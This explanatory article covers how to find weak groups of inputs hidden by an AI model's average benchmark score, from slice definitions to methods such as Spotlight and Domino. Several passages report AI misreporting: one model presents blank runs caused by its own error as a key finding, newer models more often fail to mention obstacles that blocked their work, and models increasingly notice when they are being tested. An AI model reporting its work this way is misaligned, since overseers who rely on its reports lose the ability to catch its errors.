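# How to find where an AI model fails when its average benchmark score looks good

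## What is a failure region?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers use it to measure an AI model and compare it with others. Some items are multiple choice, and a short program can check which option the model picked. Others are open-ended, and for those the evaluators usually write a rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. A human expert or a grader model (a language model used to judge another model's outputs) then applies the rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its guidance *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators check any grader model against human judgements on a representative sample.

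Evaluators then average the grades, which usually gives the model's accuracy. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. Accuracy is an aggregate score, a single number that summarises a model's results over a whole test set.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model answers 950 of them correctly. Its aggregate score is 95%, and the other 50 inputs are failure cases, which are single inputs on which the grader marks the output wrong. The grader can err. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks, used a second model to audit the failures, and it flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. A slice is any group of inputs that share some property, whether or not that property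 is related to failure. The 100 questions about tenancy law form a slice, and so do all the questions longer than fifty words.

Suppose the model gets 70 of the tenancy questions right, and 880 of the remaining 900. Tenancy law is then a failure region, a slice on which the model fails more often than elsewhere by a stated margin. If the model fails there because it keeps applying the wrong country's law, that is a failure mode, a recurring kind of mistake with a common cause.

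### The formal definition

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, put the idea of an underperforming slice into symbols. Let $S=1$ for inputs inside the slice and $S=0$ for inputs outside it, let $\ell$ be a measure of performance such as accuracy, and let $\epsilon$ be the margin. The model underperforms on the slice when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=0] - \epsilon$$

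In words, average performance inside the slice is lower than average performance outside it by more than a margin $\epsilon$, which depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at 10 accuracy points for the models they trained themselves. Accuracy is 70% inside the tenancy slice and 97.8% outside it, a gap well above that margin.

Their opening example is a set of models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Earlier researchers had found that these models relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device doctors typically use during treatment. The models therefore often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

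Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare the slice with the whole population, including the slice itself, instead of with everything outside it. Their inequality also points the other way, but only because they measure loss, which rises as performance gets worse. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, also compare the slice with the whole population, but they use accuracy.

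A line of arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. If the slice holds a share $p$ of the data, overall accuracy is $p$ times the accuracy inside plus $(1-p)$ times the accuracy outside, and so

$$\text{gap to the whole} = (1-p) \times \text{gap to the rest}$$

The two gaps are close for a small slice such as tenancy law, which is 27.8 points below the rest and 25 below the whole. They can differ much more for a large slice. If a model scores 80% on 600 questions and 95% on the other 400, it scores 86% overall. The larger slice is 15 points below the rest but only 6 below the whole, so with a 10-point margin it is a failure region under Domino's rule but not under the whole-population rule. At that margin, a slice with 90% or more of the data can never qualify under the whole-population rule, even if the model gets every item in it wrong. Adding more items of the weak kind to the test set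 also shrinks the gap to the whole, even though the model is no better at them. The word "elsewhere" in the definition of a failure region means that the slice is compared with the rest of the data, as in Domino.

Neither inequality is enough by itself. If all 50 failure cases are put into one group, accuracy is 0% inside it and 100% outside, but we learn nothing new about the failures. This is why these researchers also want a slice to be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person could recognise and name. For example, an engineer can collect more photographs of "stop signs in snow", an example from Johnson and colleagues, but can't do the same for a random set of misclassified images.

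### Embeddings and distance

Coherence is hard to compute, even though people recognise it easily. The usual substitute is closeness between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, designed so that similar inputs are close together. Slice discovery, the automatic search for weak groups that nobody named in advance, mostly uses embeddings.

In an embedding with only two numbers, the first might measure how medical a text is and the second how legal. A question about drug doses might get (0.9, 0.1), one about side effects (0.8, 0.2) and one about eviction (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two embeddings, depends on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity is 0.99 between the two medical questions and 0.22 between the dose question and the eviction question. Real embeddings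 have far more numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings.

This toy embedding leaves out negation. Adding "not" to the question about doses need not change either number, though the correct answer may be completely different. Real embeddings have a milder form of the same problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its simple negation. One embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine models compared, eight placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie.

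The polar bear example is somewhat atypical. Among pairs that people had rated as very similar, the paraphrase was closer 77% of the time. Among pairs rated only roughly similar, it was closer about half the time. Cao concludes that these embeddings prioritize topic and sentence structure over negation. He proposes changing which texts are neighbours by giving more weight to the numbers that carry information about negation, but only for tasks where negation matters.

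The choice of distance also matters. The two tips of a horseshoe are close in a straight line but far apart along the metal. Yu and colleagues argue that data of this kind tends to lie along a curved shape, and that distance should be measured along that shape. They approximate the shape by linking each item to its nearest neighbours, then score a slice by how densely its members link to one another. On a collection of face photographs, this score rose every time they narrowed a group to a more specific one. Variance, which uses straight-line distance, sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

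So "region" and "boundary" are only meaningful relative to an embedding or some other chosen set of dimensions. If we arrange the 1,000 questions by subject, the 30 tenancy failures sit together, with a boundary between tenancy law and, say, employment law. The same failures could be spread across the whole range if we arrange the questions by length instead.

### Region and mode

Two awkward cases show why it pays to keep the words apart.

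The first is a model that misreads negation in every subject. If one question in ten contains a "not", spread evenly over the subjects, and the model gets half of those wrong and everything else right, its aggregate score is 95%, the same as before. It also scores 95% in each subject, including tenancy law, medicine and geography, so a map arranged by subject contains no failure region. But the model scores 50% on questions with a negation and 100% on the rest. The subject map doesn't show this gap because it has no dimension for negation.

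Real models fail in a similar way. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, then asked them again. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model might still answer "Madrid". The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases on average. This happened on all six benchmarks, which covered factual recall, logical reasoning and images, but the rates varied. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 26% of cases on one set of image questions and 65% on one set of logic questions. A map of failures by subject would show some difference between subjects, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model's problem was logic rather than negation.

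These errors count as a failure mode, and not just a lot of similar-looking errors, because there is evidence that they share a cause. Yoon and colleagues looked inside several of the open models and found that a negation works by suppressing the original answer while promoting a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". When the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer. This could also explain why models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

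In the opposite case, a model fails on one legal topic for three unrelated reasons. Of the 30 tenancy failures, say ten come from a statute that changed after the model's training, ten from errors in calculating interest on deposits, and ten from misreading clauses with nested exceptions. Tenancy law is still a failure region by either definition, but no single failure mode explains it. An engineer who corrects only the model's knowledge of the statute will raise accuracy on the topic from 70% to 80% and still have a failure region. The arithmetic errors probably aren't specific to tenancy and may well appear in tax questions too.

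### Systematic failure and random error

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove this randomness, partly because of how the provider batches requests. It recommends running several trials per item.

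Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times. A prompt is a consistent failure if the model never answers it correctly, and flaky if it answers correctly one to five times. They also scored 18 models on a strict reliability test, which a model passes only if it answers four versions of a task correctly four times each. On average, about half of the models' shortfall on this test came from consistent failures and half from flakiness.

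If a model fails a prompt in all six runs, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, but the model may still succeed occasionally. A model that fails the prompt 10% of the time would fail all six runs by chance once in a million sets of six, while a model that fails 70% of the time would do so in about 12% of sets.

Either pattern can produce the same average. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, results for the same question were more consistent from run to run, but results differed more between questions, so there are more weak spots to find.

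Some researchers test two versions of an item instead of running the same one repeatedly. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, pairs each question with two sets of documents. One Gemini model was 10.7 times more likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong than when it had got it right. For the other models, the figure ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The paper concludes that most errors come from consistent false beliefs. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because if some questions are harder than others, a model will tend to miss both versions of the harder ones even if each error is a guess.

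Repeating the same wrong answer across runs is a better sign of a failure region. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports a test in which models had to follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Independent guesses would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

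Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the distinction into a formula. They took at least 30 samples per question in most of their tests and split a model's error into bias, the pull towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among answers. Their headline measure is variance as a share of total error. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that this share is easy to misread. For multiple-choice questions they show that it comes to roughly

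$$\frac{1-\hat{p}_m}{1-\hat{p}_g}$$

where $\hat{p}_m$ is the fraction of samples that give the model's most common answer and $\hat{p}_g$ the fraction that give the correct one. A model that is right eight times out of nine has the same value for both, and scores 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one once, scores 0.125. Hägele and colleagues do say that their measure is relative, and that a model can make fewer errors while a larger share of them is scatter. But anyone who wants to know how often a model fails needs the counts as well. Graham and colleagues add that varying answers needn't be errors at all, since a question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options.

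Repeated sampling can also filter out the noise. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems by swapping names and numbers. They sampled many answers to each version and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong. The more votes they used, the more the remaining failures clustered. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model run at low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. In one case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. This failure region has a sharp boundary, but the boundary depends on the value of one fraction, so an embedding arranged by topic probably wouldn't separate 2/7 from 3/7.

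"Random" has a second sense in this literature. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) uses it for errors that differ from one another and have no single root cause, such as novel misspellings. It contrasts these with systematic errors, which one fix can clear up together. An error that is random in this sense can still happen on every run. Conversely, a model that fails on 40% of runs for every question in a subject is flaky on each question, but the subject is still a failure region. A failure can also repeat without extending to similar questions. In one group of four closely matched spatial puzzles, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same puzzle, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three puzzles had 11 wrong answers in total.

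## What does a single benchmark score hide?

Suppose a model answers 92% of the questions correctly on 95% of a benchmark's items, and only 40% on the other 5%. Its aggregate score is

$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 89.4\%$$

Another model scores 89.4% on both groups. We'll call this one the even model and the first one the uneven model. Each gets 1,060 of the benchmark's 10,000 items wrong, so their overall scores are the same. But the uneven model fails 300 of the 500 items in the small group, while the even model fails 53. A person whose questions all come from that group would see the uneven model fail 60% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the even model. A person whose questions all come from the large group would be slightly better off with the uneven model, which fails 8% of the time there.

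Real use may involve a different mix of questions from the test. If one question in five comes from the weak group, the uneven model's accuracy falls to 81.6%, and if half do, it falls to 66%. The even model stays at 89.4% in both cases. Some failures may also do more harm than others. If a failure in the weak group does ten times the usual harm, the uneven model's errors do as much harm as 3,760 ordinary ones, and the even model's as much as 1,537. If nobody cares about the questions in that group, the uneven model is the better choice.

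An average does put a floor under the score of any group, but the floor is only useful for large ones. If the aggregate score is $A$, a group that makes up a share $p$ of the items must have an accuracy of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-A}{p}$$

A model that scores 89.4% on a benchmark must score at least 78.8% on any half of the items and at least 47% on any fifth. It can score zero on a group that makes up 10.6% of the items or less.

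### Variation inside a benchmark

A model's scores can vary widely between topics within one benchmark. Didolkar and colleagues (2024) split results on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, by topic and found scores from 27% to 74%, with an overall score of 54%. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites this result.

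A score of 27% on a topic may mean that the model is unusually weak there, or that the problems are harder. Comparing two models on the same problems controls for difficulty. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also computes versions of it for particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. A software company choosing by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

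GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, shows a similar pattern on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in eleven domains, from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They chose the domains where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That choice is reasonable, but a different set of domains could put another model first. Benchmarks also tend to test some concepts more than others, often without anyone having decided how much each should count.

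### One score, several abilities

Any percentage mixes up how able the test-taker is and how hard the questions are. Psychometricians, who measure abilities and traits from patterns of test answers, separate the two with item response theory. In a common version of it, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Take an item of difficulty 1. If its discrimination is 2, a test-taker of ability 0 has a 12% chance of getting it right and one of ability 2 has an 88% chance. If its discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. A statistician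 fits them all together to a large table of who answered which item correctly.

The multidimensional version gives each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the usual form is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2-d)}}$$

where $d$ does the job of difficulty. Suppose $\theta_1$ is reasoning, $\theta_2$ is safety, and an item draws on both equally. A model with 2 for reasoning and 0 for safety then has exactly the same chance as a model with 0 for reasoning and 2 for safety. A benchmark made up of such items would give both models the same score.

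*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies this approach to language models. It analyzes the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Researchers use six of these benchmarks to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety, but Ai2 did not give the method these labels. The method still found two dominant dimensions that matched those categories, and it found the same two each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

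Most benchmarks lined up with their labels. Some did not, as a selection of five shows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
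| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | 0.89 (inverse) | 0.21 |

The figures give the size of each correlation but not its sign, because the direction of a dimension found this way is arbitrary. The sign matters only for WMDP, where models with stronger general reasoning scored lower.

WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm, and Ai2 counts either a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired response. A model can therefore score well because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge. This scoring is fine for measuring how much dangerous knowledge people can get out of a model. It becomes a problem when someone averages WMDP with other safety benchmarks and treats the result as a measure of good conduct, because a developer could raise that average just by building a less capable model.

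HarmBench as a whole tracks the safety dimension well, but not all of its parts do. Its standard questions (such as a request for a phishing email) and its contextual ones, which supply extra material to work with, track it well. Its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", track it much less and lean towards general reasoning. So a model that refuses the lyrics and writes some of the phishing emails could get the same total score as a model that does the opposite, though few people would call them equally safe.

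WildJailbreak, another of the ten safety benchmarks, has 2,250 items, including 250 harmless prompts meant to catch models that refuse too much. If every item counts equally, a model that refuses everything scores 89% despite failing every harmless prompt.

BBQ has the opposite problem from WMDP, because a poor score may have nothing to do with safety. One question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias. But answering it also requires keeping track of who did what, so a weak model may get it wrong without relying on a stereotype.

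Ai2 tested how much a single score leaves out by predicting whether a model would get a particular unseen question right. Predictions that assumed a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall were right 70% of the time, while BenchMIRT's were right 79% of the time. The nine-point difference is a lower estimate of the missing information, because BenchMIRT has two broad dimensions and would probably miss a weakness confined to tenancy law or to negation. Ai2 also points out that the dimensions depend on the benchmarks used, so a different set could produce different ones. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

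These are also correlations across models, so they can't show that any given model uses reasoning to answer a BBQ question. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct test in *Benchmark Profiling*, damaging one ability at a time inside a model to see which benchmark scores fell.

They began with a list of ten abilities, adapted from research on human intelligence, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of stored facts. For each ability they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions meant to test that ability alone. They then estimated how much each of the model's internal weights mattered for those questions, by multiplying the weight by the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as the weight changes. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights in one type of layer to zero and ran the damaged model on ten standard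 benchmarks. Their Ability Impact Score is

$$\frac{\text{original score} - \text{damaged score}}{\text{original score} - \text{chance score}}$$

For example, if a model scores 85% on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, and falls to 70% after the damage, the impact score is (85 − 70)/(85 − 25), or 0.25. A score near 1 means the benchmark depends heavily on the ability. A negative score means the model did better without the ability, which happened in some cases.

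Every benchmark drew on several abilities, and the one its label suggests was often not the main one. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended most on recalling facts and understanding how the things in a text are related, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, which is supposed to test logic, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction.

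This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Each ability is represented by 2,000 questions that may also test other abilities, so weights that matter for "recalling facts" may matter for plain reading too. The detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with checks on two others of similar size. A larger model might solve the same problems in another way. Still, the method supports the same broad conclusion as BenchMIRT, though it works very differently. It also suggests that a low GSM8K score isn't enough to show that a model needs more practice at arithmetic.

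### Equal scores, unequal work

Two models can also tie on a very broad index but differ greatly in what they can do for an employer. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the output against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in the October round, with an average of 65%.

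In November Epoch tested their successors. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable scored 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models in the round met the employee standard on any task. The two models compared in October also had similar index scores but did equally well at the work, so a reader could not have used the index to predict which pair would differ.

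The gap calls for some caution. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. A single task can therefore move a model's average by up to nine points, and strong results on a few tasks could account for most of a 17-point lead. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives looser support for the gap. It collected benchmark results and users' reactions, which were mostly negative, and found that Astra did very well on hard problems but often struggled to work out what the user wanted. People who post about a new model are hardly a random sample, but most benchmarks don't test for the problem they describe, because benchmark questions usually state exactly what is required.

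Epoch's 65% is also an average over rubric items, and Hong and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean the models did two-thirds of the job. The models may have earned their marks on the easier items, and an employer would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. The average counts this error as a few lost marks, even though it spoils the experiment's conclusion.

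The list of tasks also changes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average then covers only tasks that models still fail, so it understates how much of the work they can do.

Steady safety scores can mislead in the same way. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially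 reduce these omissions.

An average would have hidden this. If two of 20 tests drop by 20 points and the others stay level, the mean falls by only two points, and small gains on the other tests could cancel that drop. The omissions matter more than their share of the tests suggests, because someone who reads an agent's report instead of checking its work relies on the report to learn what went wrong. If the agent doesn't mention the missing file, its other errors become harder to catch too.

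Level scores can also be a bad sign. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, partly because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. He also expects the challenge itself to grow, so he concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This is a judgement about the trend, not a measurement, but it identifies an assumption behind every comparison of scores over time, which is that the test still measures the same thing.

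Tests that share the label "alignment" can also measure different behaviors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on GDPx's alignment domain, about four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Both results can be true because a model can get better at asking permission while getting worse at admitting to obstacles.

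### When an average is enough

An average score is informative because abilities are correlated. In Ai2's data, all six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the same dimension, at between 0.67 and 0.97. A model that does well on one of them will usually do well on the others, so a single number carries much of the information in all six. The plain average was also slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on randomly held-out questions.

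The overall average is also less noisy than the score for any one group. On a 1,000-item test, the margin of error on the uneven model's 89.4% is about two points either way. The weak group has only 50 of those items, so the margin on its 40% is about 14 points. Small groups can also look weak by chance. If the even model's 1,000 items are split at random into 20 groups of 50, the lowest group will score about 81% on average. GDPx has about 19 tasks per domain, so a claim about any one domain rests on far less evidence than the overall ranking does.

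A decision often needs one ranking. A company choosing a default model for all its staff can't act on forty scores that rank the models differently. It has to weigh them against each other, and an average at least uses weights that other people can see and dispute.

The average score is the right number to use when the test questions resemble those in real use and all failures are about equally serious, because it estimates the share of requests that will go wrong. It is also a sensible way to track progress over several years, or to notice that an update has made a model much worse in all areas.

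The argument from correlation applies only to differences between models. If every model lost the same 30 points on questions containing a negation, the rankings and correlations would stay the same, so neither would reveal the problem. Ai2 found that it could keep the 10% of questions that best separate strong models from weak ones and still reach nearly the same conclusions about which models were stronger. But this method would be especially likely to drop questions that strong models fail as often as weak ones, and those are the questions that make up a failure region shared by all the models. Ai2 warns that someone could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

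These arguments also don't justify treating two models with equal averages as interchangeable, or approving a model for a specialised use because its general score is high. A tenants' advice service choosing between the even and the uneven model needs to know how each scores on tenancy law, measured with enough questions to keep the margin of error small.

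## How are weak groups found by grouping similar inputs?

Slice discovery looks for weak groups that have no label. The tenants' advice service can ask for a score on tenancy law because it already knows that tenancy law matters, but perhaps nobody there has thought to label the questions that depend on a deadline. Most slice discovery methods embed every input, look for areas where the model gets many neighbouring inputs wrong, and then describe what the inputs in each area share. They need graded inputs that the model didn't see in training, because models get nearly all of their training data right.

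### A worked example

Suppose the service has ten test questions and an embedding with two numbers. The first number is 0 for repairs and 3 for rent. The second runs from 0 to 4 and measures how much the answer depends on dates. The model gets four questions wrong:

| Dependence on dates | Repairs (0) | Rent (3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | right |
| 1 | right | right |
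| 0 | right | right |

K-means, a standard clustering method, divides points into a chosen number of groups so that the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups is as small as possible. For two groups, splitting these questions by topic gives a total of 20, and splitting off the four that depend most on dates gives 27.5, so k-means splits them by topic. The model fails 40% of the questions in each group, the same as its overall rate, so plain clustering reveals no weakness.

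A simple way to make the clustering account for errors is to give each question a third number, which is 0 if the model was right and $w$ if it was wrong. The topic split has right and wrong answers in both groups, so its total rises to $20 + 2.4w^2$. The date split puts all the wrong answers in one group and all the right answers in the other, so its total stays at 27.5. With $w=1$, the topic split still has the lower total, at 22.4. With $w=2$, its total is 29.6, so k-means switches to the date split.

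Too much weight on errors can also group unrelated wrong answers together. Suppose the model also gets the repairs question at (0, 0) wrong, and that question has nothing to do with dates. With $w=4$, the split with the lowest total, 35.2, puts all five wrong answers in one group, which has a 100% failure rate but no common theme. Leaving the repairs error among its neighbours would give a total of 40.8.

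Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so adding the error as one more has little influence on the clusters. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that clustering with the loss added this way often missed weak groups, probably for this reason. Published methods differ largely in how they balance error against how close the inputs are.

### Searching for one bad area

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, don't divide up the whole data set. They search for one compact area where the model does badly. Their embedding comes from the model itself: it is the list of numbers in the final hidden layer, the last internal step before the output. The spotlight is a sphere in this space with centre $\mu$, and it gives the input at position $x_i$ a weight of

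$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0)$$

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ means a smaller sphere. The method then chooses the centre and the size to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\tau} \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on input $i$. In words, it looks for the sphere with the highest average loss that still holds a total weight of at least $S$. Without this minimum, the sphere could shrink onto the single worst input.

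The search starts with a sphere that covers the whole data set, then moves and shrinks it step by step. To find a second weak area, d'Eon and colleagues lower the losses of the inputs already under the spotlight and search again. They have to choose $S$, which controls the spotlight's size, by eye. Spotlights covering about 0.1% of the data were too small to show a theme, and those covering about 10% included too many inputs that the model handled well. They chose 2% for images and 5% for other data.

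One test of the spotlight method used a model that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative. The model had learned only from English sentences, and the reviews had no language labels. Reading the reviews with the highest losses would not have revealed this problem, because almost all of those were labelling mistakes. One called a CD "a waste of money" but was rated four or five stars.

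A person has to describe the groups that Spotlight finds. For the reviews, d'Eon and colleagues listed the words that were unusually common under each spotlight, and identified the Spanish group from words like "que" and "como". On chest X-rays, they could recognize groups of images with very high contrast or a letter "R" at the side, but said they didn't know enough radiology to judge the other groups.

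### Dividing up the whole data set

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, finds several weak groups at once and describes them. It starts with a cross-modal embedding, which places images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". For everyday photographs, they used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each item came from one of 25 hidden groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which group each item belongs to and updating the groups to match. It tries to maximise

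$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{25} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is group $j$, $z_i$ is the item's embedding, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction. The exponent $\gamma$ does the job of $w$ in the example with ten questions. Suppose an item's label has a probability of 90% in one group and 50% in another. With $\gamma=1$ the label favours the first group by a factor of 1.8. With $\gamma=10$, the value used in the experiments, it does so by a factor of about 357, enough to compete with the many numbers in the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower $\gamma$ if the groups look incoherent and raise it if the model does well on them.

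Some of the 25 groups will contain mostly correct answers, so Domino keeps only the groups where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. For example, if a bird detector often reports birds in photographs of empty sky, almost all the true labels in that group are "no bird" but many of the predictions are "bird", so the gap is large. However, the gap can be zero even when the model fails. If half the photographs in a group had birds and the model got every one wrong, both mixes would be half and half. Domino reduces this risk by starting each group with items that nearly all share one label and one prediction.

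To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common class. For the photographs of empty sky, this removes what they share with every other photograph without a bird and leaves mostly sky. Domino then picks the phrase from a list whose text embedding best matches the remainder, so the description can only be as precise as the phrases on the list. For one image collection, the candidate phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

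### Following the data's own surface

A Gaussian group in Domino is a rounded cloud, and a spotlight is a sphere. Neither fits a group that lies along a curve, such as a horseshoe. Yu and colleagues call the curved shape behind the data a manifold, a surface that may curve overall but looks flat from close up, as the Earth's does. Their graph of it links each item to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. Let $q_{ij}=1$ if item $j$ is one of item $i$'s neighbours, and 0 if it isn't. The manifold compactness of a slice $\hat{S}$ is

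$$MC(\hat{S}) = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}|} \sum_{i,j \in \hat{S}} q_{ij}$$

This score is the average number of an item's ten neighbours that are in the same slice, so it can't exceed 10. For the ten tenancy questions, we can use two neighbours each instead of ten. The four failures then score 1, because each has one of its two neighbours in the group. Four questions scattered over the table can score 0, and the five repairs questions score 2, the maximum.

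The method gives each item a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which says how far it belongs to the slice, and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i} w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

The first term rewards high loss, and the second rewards links inside the slice. The constraint limits the slice to a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ items. A commercial optimisation program finds the weights, and the items with the highest weights become the slice. To look for another slice, the user removes the first and runs the method again.

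The result depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the slice can hold four of the tenancy questions, and each wrong answer has a loss of 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the four failures score 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, while the four repairs questions that depend most on dates score 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5, so the method picks the failures. With $\lambda=1$, the scores are 8 and 9, so it picks the more compact repairs group, even though the model gets half of it right. In their case studies, Yu and colleagues guarded against this by tuning $\lambda$ on held-out data. They chose the most compact slice whose accuracy was well below average (15 points below for image classification).

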